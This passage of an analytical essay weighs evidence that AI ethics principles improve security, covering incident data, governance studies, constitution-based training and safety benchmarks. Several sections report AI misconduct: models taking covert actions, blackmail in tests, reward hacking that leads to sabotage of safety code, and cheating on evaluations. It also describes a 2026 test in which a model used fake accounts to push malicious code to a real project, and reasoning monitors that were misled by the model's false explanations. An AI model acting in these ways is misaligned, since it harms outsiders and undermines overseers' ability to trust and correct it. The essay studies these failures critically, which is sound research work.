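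Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If a faulty model wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people, a database could reasonably record 1 incident or 1,000.

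The collection method can affect incident counts even more than the definition of an incident. The OECD's monitor, which automatically searches news in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, recorded 362 in all of 2025.

Neither database records how much organisations use AI. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Incidents per use would have fallen by 22% if AI use doubled over that period, but risen by 24% if it grew by a quarter.

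A careful company can also look worse than a careless one because it finds more of its own failures. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents in a year and detects eight, while a careless one has 20 and detects four. The careful company has half as many incidents but reports twice as many. Automated monitoring doesn't remove this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

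### What 480 incidents can show

The closest attempt to connect governance with real incidents is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026). The study searched reports of 480 incidents selected from the AI Incident Database for signs that the organisation had followed rules from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law or NIST's framework. In 77.1% of cases, it found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes into use.

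All 480 organisations or systems had an incident, so the study can't show whether monitoring prevents incidents. To show that, it would need the share of organisations without incidents that lack monitoring. Suppose, for simplicity, that 77% of the organisations with incidents lacked monitoring and 23% had it. If 77% of all organisations lack monitoring, those with and without it are equally likely to have an incident. If only half lack it, those without it are more than three times as likely to have an incident. If 90% lack it, those with monitoring are almost three times as likely to appear in the database, perhaps because they detect more incidents.

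Mumtaz and colleagues mainly compared incidents that organisations discovered themselves with those that outsiders discovered. They classified 87.5% of the first group as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, but only 5.3% of the second. Much of this gap follows from the scoring, because they used the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so detecting its own incident already helped an organisation's score. Only 24 incidents were self-detected, and the researchers acknowledge that the organisations involved may have been better run in other ways.

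News reports are a poor record of compliance. A journalist describing a harmful chatbot has little reason to mention the company's monitoring, so its absence from the reports doesn't prove there was none. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

The findings are even less informative about attackers. Mumtaz and colleagues cut their sample from 1,123 incidents to 568 by removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation, and later removed scams and impersonation. That was reasonable in a study of how organisations govern their own systems, but it excluded many cases in which somebody deliberately used AI to cause harm.

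### How large would a useful study be?

Suppose 4% of organisations without a programme have an incident each year, and the programme reduces this to 2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist (5% significance). With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of organisations needed in each group is approximately

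n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen significance and power. For a fall from 4% to 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 organisations per group. On average, about 46 organisations in the 4% group and 23 in the 2% group would then have an incident.

The required size depends heavily on the rates, as the same formula shows:

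| Fall in the share with an incident each year | Organisations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 8% to 4% | 550 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 235,000 |

If a quarter of the incidents in the 4% example were attacks, the attack rate would be 1%, and a study of security alone would need about 4,700 organisations per group to detect a halving. The last row, which uses the rate from the public database, shows why researchers can't just wait for incidents to appear there. They would have to ask organisations directly, using one definition of an incident, and preferably check the answers against insurance claims or internal records.

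A longer study could use fewer organisations. If each organisation kept the same practices and yearly risk for five years, about 240 organisations per group would be enough to detect the fall in yearly risk from 4% to 2%. Firms that already survey executives could easily recruit that many, although few companies would leave their AI systems or policies unchanged for five years.

A large sample wouldn't correct a biased comparison. With 1,140 volunteers in each group, researchers could measure a difference very precisely even if it came entirely from which companies had chosen to adopt the programme.

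### Security practices with measured effects

The evidence is better for conventional cyber security, partly because its practices are more specific. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on users' access and defences against malicious software. The UK government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without them.

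The scheme probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Organisations that apply for a certificate may already take security more seriously, and some would have had few claims without it. Many smaller British organisations also receive free cyber insurance with their certificate, which could bring in low-risk organisations that wouldn't otherwise have bought insurance, or that forget they can claim. But even if selection accounted for much of the 92%, an insurer would still have counted claims from organisations with a known set of controls, which is a more objective outcome than any in the responsible AI surveys.

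Memory-safe programming languages offer stronger evidence about a narrower problem. In older languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let software read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory it should not, and attackers often exploit such mistakes. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Google reported in November 2025 that it had found one potential vulnerability of this kind in about five million lines of Rust in its Android operating system, and had fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines, which would amount to about 5,000 in the same amount of code.

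Google's engineers chose which parts of Android to write in Rust, and these may have been easier to make secure. Attackers and researchers have also had less time to examine the newer code. These differences could exaggerate Rust's benefit, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold, especially since how Rust prevents these mistakes is well understood. The result covers only one class of vulnerability and does not measure successful attacks.

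Researchers could study responsible AI programmes in much the same way by focusing on one practice, such as independent testing before release. An insurer that covers losses from AI could offer free testing to a randomly chosen half of its customers, then compare the claims of everyone who received the offer with the claims of everyone who didn't. If it instead compared tested customers with untested ones, the more careful customers could again select themselves into the tested group, because some customers would refuse the offer and others would arrange their own tests.

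## Do models trained on written principles behave more securely?

Giving human developers a code of ethics to read made no measurable difference to their decisions. But the developer of a language model can train it on the text until its answers change. This could make the model harder for attackers to misuse and less likely to attack other people's systems itself while working on a task. The second risk has become a practical concern now that models act as agents.

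### How a text becomes training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the basic method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained to be helpful, which would answer almost anything, and had it correct itself against a list of 16 principles. In an invented example, a user asks how to read a partner's private messages:

1. The model writes a draft that explains how to do it.
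2. A program picks a principle at random, such as one against unethical or illegal help, and asks the model what is wrong with the draft. The model answers that the draft would help someone invade another person's privacy.
3. The program asks the model to rewrite the draft. The new version declines to help and explains why.
4. The model criticises and revises its answer several more times, each time against a randomly chosen principle.
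5. The developers keep the request and the revised answer, discard the criticism, and train the model to give answers like this straight away.

In a second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a scoring model. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, its estimate of the probability that A is better is

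P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for high-scoring answers. The finished model doesn't need the principles as input, because they have already shaped its training data.

People who compared the results judged the model trained on written principles less harmful than one trained on human ratings. But the developers had both changed the rules and replaced the human judges with a model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles. Using more of the principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores of the revised answers.

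### Current practice

Newer models reason in writing before they answer, and developers now train that reasoning too. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model each request with the relevant part of the company's safety policy. The model worked out how the policy applied and then answered. A second model, also given the policy, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the remaining examples and trained the model on them, so that it learned to recall the policy by itself.

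The texts have also grown. OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, a long document on how its models should behave, several times in 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that gives reasons for most of its rules. Anthropic says it uses Claude to turn the constitution into training material, including conversations where the constitution is relevant and rankings of possible answers.

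Both documents include a rule that an agent should treat any instructions it finds in a web page or file as information, not orders. This is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A model that follows the rule is more secure, but only because its developer wrote a security requirement into the text. It would be much more interesting if training on general ethics had the same effect.

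### Comparisons with and without the principles

Several experiments compare models before and after training on a written text, or with and without one component of the training.

| What the developers added | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against covert action, for OpenAI's o3 | Covert actions in tests | 13% | 0.4% |
| Ethical reasoning in examples of good conduct | Misconduct in tests | 15% | 3% |
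| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AI | Blackmail in a simulated dilemma | 65% | 19% |
| Filters trained from a list of written rules | Successful jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% |

The first row comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. Covert actions included lying and secretly sabotaging a task. The trained models took far fewer covert actions, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this suspicion itself reduces covert actions.

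The next two rows come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The original model misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training it on examples of good conduct in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Both versions taught the same conduct, so this is the best evidence here that ethical reasoning in particular improves behavior. However, the tests measured how the model behaves when tempted. They had no attacker, so they did not measure how well it resists manipulation.

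The last row does involve attacks, in the form of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote rules about which content was allowed in areas such as chemistry, generated training examples from them, and trained separate filters to check the model's inputs and outputs. The filters blocked most of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Here written rules led to a measured security benefit, but they were a detailed list of prohibited and permitted content, and the filters enforced them regardless of what the model itself had learned about ethics.

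Training a model on whom to obey also helps. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, to prioritize its developer's instructions over conflicting ones from users or web pages. It became much better at resisting attempts to extract its hidden instructions and also resisted jailbreaks its training hadn't covered, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

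### Insecure code and wider misconduct

Training can also make a model behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They asked the trained model eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were seriously objectionable, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

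The researchers also trained two comparison models, and both behaved normally. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class. The flaws alone therefore didn't cause the change in behavior. The original model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant that harms people who trust it.

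Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined the internal activity of such models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern that was also strong when a model processed text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving one behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misbehavior.

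Cheating in training can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. When they later asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't go on to do worse things.

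These experiments are good evidence that models connect security and ethics internally. They show that teaching a model to write insecure code, or to cheat, can damage its ethics, but not that better ethics makes a model write more secure code or resist an attacker. The connection also has limits, since Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model still refused most plainly harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them.

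### The July 2026 test

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a model that could recognise harm and caused trouble anyway. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave it hacking exercises that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off.

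In the worst case, the model first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never did, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

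The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers went back to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

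After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The explicit prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, whereas evidence that a real person would be harmed had no visible effect. In this situation, a specific order changed the model's behavior far more than facts from which it could have worked out the right conduct.

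Much of Mythos 5's reasoning was poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files all the time. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. Other models also acted in ways that conflicted with their answers. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

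Asking a model about ethics is therefore a weak test of what it will do as an agent, just as giving developers a questionnaire is a weak test of the software they write.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It considered the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a different exercise. In its September assessment of the earlier case, Anthropic faulted the model for biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the model had goals beyond the task. It also withdrew its first explanation, that the model had simply believed it was in a simulation, because what the model wrote was not enough to support so strong a claim.

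Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the earlier attack because the biased reasoning also led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Being able to read a model's explanation is therefore of little use if the explanation is false and the overseer believes it.

### Why did newer models attack less?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

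| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
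| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult. A more capable but otherwise similar model might well attack. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The attack rate fell sharply from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models, and Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. If a low attack rate partly reflects skill at spotting tests, it is a doubtful measure of how securely a model behaves.

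The rate also depends heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, those two models did so 1% of the time or less. The models rank in the same order in both evaluations, which is evidence that the improvement is real, but the 1% figure is not a general estimate of how likely Opus 5 is to attack somebody.

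Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't used in training. The added exercises may explain part of the improvement, although Anthropic found no single cause of the original fault. The comparison covered training exercises in general, so it doesn't show what the constitution contributed.

The different kinds of security also don't improve together. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result then recorded on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Mythos 5 was therefore unusually hard for outsiders to hijack, even though it was unusually ready to attack them. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in AISI's scenarios and resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, when working as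 an agent, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. A buyer would need results on attacks against outsiders, prompt injection and malicious requests, and a further set where safeguards vary between languages.

### Comparing models that developers have already released

Misconduct in tests includes cheating as well as attacks on outsiders. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, models searched the internet for solutions and probed the testing software to get the answers.

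When a developer's models cheat or attack less than others, its written principles may not be the reason. In AISI's attack scenarios, rates for Anthropic's models ranged from 60% to 0%, so something other than the developer's general approach must matter a great deal. The models also differ in size, age, training data and the tasks that reinforcement learning rewarded. A developer could reduce cheating without written principles by removing training tasks that reward it.

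CyberScoop reports that in AISI's study, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The researchers suspected that differences in training and alignment techniques were responsible instead. Developers control these techniques, but written principles are only one part of them.

A developer could isolate the effect of written principles by making three copies of one partly trained model. All three would get the same tasks and the same amount of further training, but one would also learn from a general ethical text, another from specific security rules, and the third from neutral material. Testers would then measure cheating, prompt injection and attacks on outsiders in each copy. Only the company that trains a leading model can run this experiment on it, and no developer appears to have published such a comparison.

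### Written rules for teams of agents

A model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. Since the training was identical, any difference came from how the work was organised.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to prioritize either patients' lives or cost. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

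Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who were each responsible for one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems they found or treat them as somebody else's job.

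Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and share it with everyone. On the sepsis task, the specification alone helped only modestly and inconsistently. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, worked better, but the results varied across models. Only combining the specification with a safety lead reliably brought the teams back to the single agent's standard.

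The specification set out what a safe system had to achieve, and the lead had the duty and the power to act on it. The agents already had their trained principles, but none had been applying them to the finished product. The experiment covered only Claude models. It had no attacker, so it concerns how safely a team's software works in ordinary use. A team with a safety lead might still be easy to deceive, especially if an attacker could impersonate the lead.

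## Are principles the wrong place to start?

In the sepsis experiment, a written safety specification worked reliably only when one agent also had the duty and the power to act on it. Critics of AI ethics similarly complain that developers have plenty of principles but hardly anyone has the authority to enforce them. Some critics conclude that developers should start from possible harms and attacks instead of principles.

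### The comparison with medicine

The principles in AI guidelines closely resemble those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that they will work as well for AI, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles influence doctors because medicine has common aims, long-established professional norms, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.
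2. AI development lacks all four.
3. So agreement on principles is unlikely to change AI development as much as it changed medicine.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, whereas a private AI company's main legal duties are to its shareholders. Doctors have developed their norms over centuries. The American Medical Association's code gives detailed guidance on many practices, while codes for software engineers are short and theoretical. Hospitals have ethics committees and policies that turn principles into routine. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a programmer expelled by a professional body can usually keep programming.

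The contrast in accountability matters most. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. That fits the trials in which reading a code didn't change developers' answers.

But medicine built some of its accountability after stating its principles. In 1947, after the Nazi atrocities, the Nuremberg Code set out principles for research on people. The Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, and US research rules still draw on it. Mittelstadt himself accepts that the principled approach would be a success if it led to regulation with clear duties to the people affected. This has begun to happen with the EU's AI Act, which partly descends from ethics guidelines. However,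 the Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, and they won't require lenders to put applicants' interests first, as doctors must do for patients.

Weak accountability would also undermine voluntary security work. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had assessed the security of their machine-learning systems.

### Meaningless, isolated and toothless?

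Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

He calls the principles "meaningless" because words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" have so many meanings that a company can pick one to suit its existing plans. He points out that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability.

A principle can still be useful if it doesn't settle every question. Amsterdam had several conflicting measures of fairness, and no single measure would suit every system. A guideline can let developers choose a measure but require them to justify and publish their choice, and outsiders can check that they did. Amsterdam also discovered the conflict between measures only because it had set out to be fair and compared groups. But a company that chooses its own measure can pick one its system already passes.

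Munn argues that the principles are "isolated" because the technology industry and university computing courses mostly ignore ethics. He cites interviews at five companies that developed AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

Five companies are a small sample, and a bad culture can change. Many doctors once assumed they knew best, but the rather vague principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped make informed consent normal. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. These examples show that shared values can affect conduct, but not how often they do.

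"Toothless" means that breaking a principle has no consequences. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to check its AI projects against its principles, but gave the council no power to stop a project. The criticism is fair when commitments are voluntary, but institutions are as much at fault as principles. New York City's bias-audit law has financial penalties, but the city barely enforced it. An effective regulator needs staff, legal powers and a rule precise enough to test. Principles can help lawmakers decide what the rule should protect, but they can't replace staff, legal powers or precise wording.

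Munn also argues that work on principles diverts money and expertise from more useful projects, but he doesn't estimate how much. The scarcity of security tools in the OECD's catalogue is consistent with his claim, but it doesn't show that anyone moved resources from security to ethics. His alternatives include consulting the communities that AI affects, auditing systems and documenting data. Many guidelines already recommend these, so part of his case is an argument for better guidelines.

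### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical statements in place of changes in conduct. Companies have a motive to do this because publishing principles improves their reputation, may persuade lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary, and requires little change if nobody enforces the principles. Proving that a particular company did so requires comparing its statements with its conduct.

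*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studied OpenAI's statements from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the articles used "ethics" and its variants seven times, compared with 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used an ethics word. Such words were more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

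Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there was significant ethics washing at OpenAI. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they counted words and didn't examine what the company did. OpenAI also rarely mentioned ethics, which doesn't fit well with the charge that it used ethical language for show. The counts are better evidence for their other conclusion, that OpenAI came to describe its responsibilities in terms of safety and risk, which can leave out questions of justice. Even here, the counts need careful interpretation, because "policy" was common in 2017 and 2018 mainly as a technical term in reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

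### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A model can score well on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable, so benchmark scores are not necessarily better evidence than statements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was. They combined the results of 12 general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

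They used Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, when no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table shows some of the results for the 26 models, where a higher score always means safer behaviour.

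| Benchmark | What a safer model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Answers correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes similar decisions for different groups | 0.33 |
| BBQ, answer not given | Avoids guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
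| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore improve its ETHICS score by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". But three of the bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, so better scores on those probably reflect something other than capability. A high correlation doesn't mean the improvement isn't real. If capable models make fewer mistakes, users benefit, but the developer's ethics programme may have contributed nothing.

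These models are now very old. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that the link between safety scores and capability depends on how a benchmark is scored. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Their average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers counted only how often models correctly cleared safe records, the correlation was 0.16.

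R-Judge's main score has a worse problem. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, here 0.527. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with usable results, although the program can't tell safe records from unsafe ones.

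Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last on R-Judge at recognizing safe records as safe. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. In that case, greater capability would make a model look less safe, which is the opposite of safetywashing. The correlation between these two measures was −0.64 among the first seven models but 0.02 among all 18, so small samples can also mislead.

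*LPS-Bench* (2026) tested computer-use agents on long tasks and found that more capable models were generally safer. Some still took unsafe steps, relied on unchecked assumptions, or gave in to users who steered them towards harm.

### Starting from threats and hazards

The main alternative to principles is to ask what could go wrong and test for it. Galinkin adapts four practices from software security:

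- In a design review, developers trace how data enters the system, where predictions go and what happens automatically as a result. They also check that their records would let them investigate a complaint.
- In threat modelling, they list who might attack the system and how. Galinkin adds the ways in which the system itself could harm people.
- In penetration testing, authorised testers attack the whole system as users will meet it, including any filters around the model.
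- In incident response, staff limit the damage, find the cause and repair it. They need a plan for working without the system in the meantime.

This approach can uncover unfairness as well as attacks. Galinkin describes a public dataset for training malware detectors. The dataset records the language setting of the computer that produced each program. A detector could learn to treat Chinese as a warning sign and block legitimate software for Chinese speakers. A team that asked how its detector might harm users could discover this problem before release.

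Developers can present the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, for example that at most 1% of attacks of a certain kind succeed. Narrower claims support the main one, and test results or other records support each narrower claim. A critic can then challenge a specific step, which is much harder to do with a general promise to be responsible.

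Assurance cases can become mere paperwork too. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Security testing can also reassure people more than it should. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that companies use alignment training and red teaming (testing by people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) to support claims of safety that these methods can't guarantee. It compares the problem with testing ordinary software, where a program with 50 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^50 possible paths, and checking a million a second would take about 36 years. A language model accepts far more varied inputs, so testers can only sample them. A company that announces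 red teaming without saying which attacks it tried and how often they succeeded therefore gives the public little more information than an ethics statement would.

Developers can't rely on past incidents for a complete list of threats either. Tuovinen and Halunen searched six incident databases in November 2023 for cases where someone had exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. Only six fully met their criteria. In one, criminals got past the face recognition on a Chinese tax system and used false invoices to obtain $77 million. The search probably missed some cases, and attacks on AI agents have become a much greater concern since then.

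Threat modelling is more directly relevant to security than a list of principles. But Galinkin proposes a framework without reporting a trial of it, so this work doesn't show that AI developers who follow the framework have fewer incidents.

### A loan-screening model from both starting points

Suppose a lender uses a model to screen 10,000 loan applications a year. In 400 of them, the applicant overstates their income and doesn't intend to repay. The other 9,600 applicants are honest, and 2,000 of those are self-employed.

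A team that starts from principles chooses fairness, transparency and privacy. It compares approval rates by sex and ethnicity, tells refused applicants the main reason, deletes data it doesn't need and sets up an appeals process. The model passes every check, but nobody has asked what happens when applicants lie, and 300 of the 400 fraudulent applications succeed.

A team that starts from threats notices in its design review that nobody verifies applicants' stated income. Its threat model describes an applicant who can claim any income but can't alter an employer's payroll records. The team decides that at most 10% of attempts to get through with a false income may succeed. Testers submit fake applications and 75% get through, so the team adds an automatic comparison with payroll records. In the next test, 10% succeed, so the system meets the limit and passes.

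The new check also refuses 15% of honest self-employed applicants, compared with 1% of honest employees, because payroll records are a poor guide to irregular incomes. The penetration test doesn't reveal this, because the testers sent in only fraudulent applications. The fairness tests might miss it too, since they compare sexes and ethnic groups but not types of employment.

The lender could let self-employed applicants send bank statements instead. That would reduce wrongful refusals but make fraud easier, because bank statements are easier to forge.

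| | No income check | Payroll records only | Payroll records or bank statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that succeed, out of 400 | 300 (75%) | 40 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| Honest employees the check refuses, out of 7,600 | 0 | 76 (1%) | 76 (1%) |
| Honest self-employed people the check refuses, out of 2,000 | 0 | 300 (15%) | 40 (2%) |

Accepting bank statements allows 20 more frauds but prevents 260 wrongful refusals of honest applicants. If each fraud costs the lender £5,000 and each honest loan earns it £300, the change costs £100,000 and brings in £78,000. A lender that considers only its own money would keep the stricter check, which leaves it £22,000 better off. But if a wrongful refusal costs the applicant more than about £85 (£22,000 ÷ 260), accepting bank statements does less harm overall.

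Nobody had considered the self-employed when setting the security team's 10% limit, which had already ruled out bank statements. A commitment to fairness would have given the team a reason to count the applicants' losses as well as the lender's, though it wouldn't have determined the right limit.

### Whose interests does security protect?

Security methods help people protect something once they have decided what to protect and who counts as an attacker. People can disagree about both, as with the spectacle frames that defeat facial recognition. Tuovinen and Halunen also describe Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them without permission learn the wrong things. An image generator's developer would call this a poisoning attack, while an artist would call it self-defence. Both can write a correct threat model, but doing so can't settle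 who is in the right.

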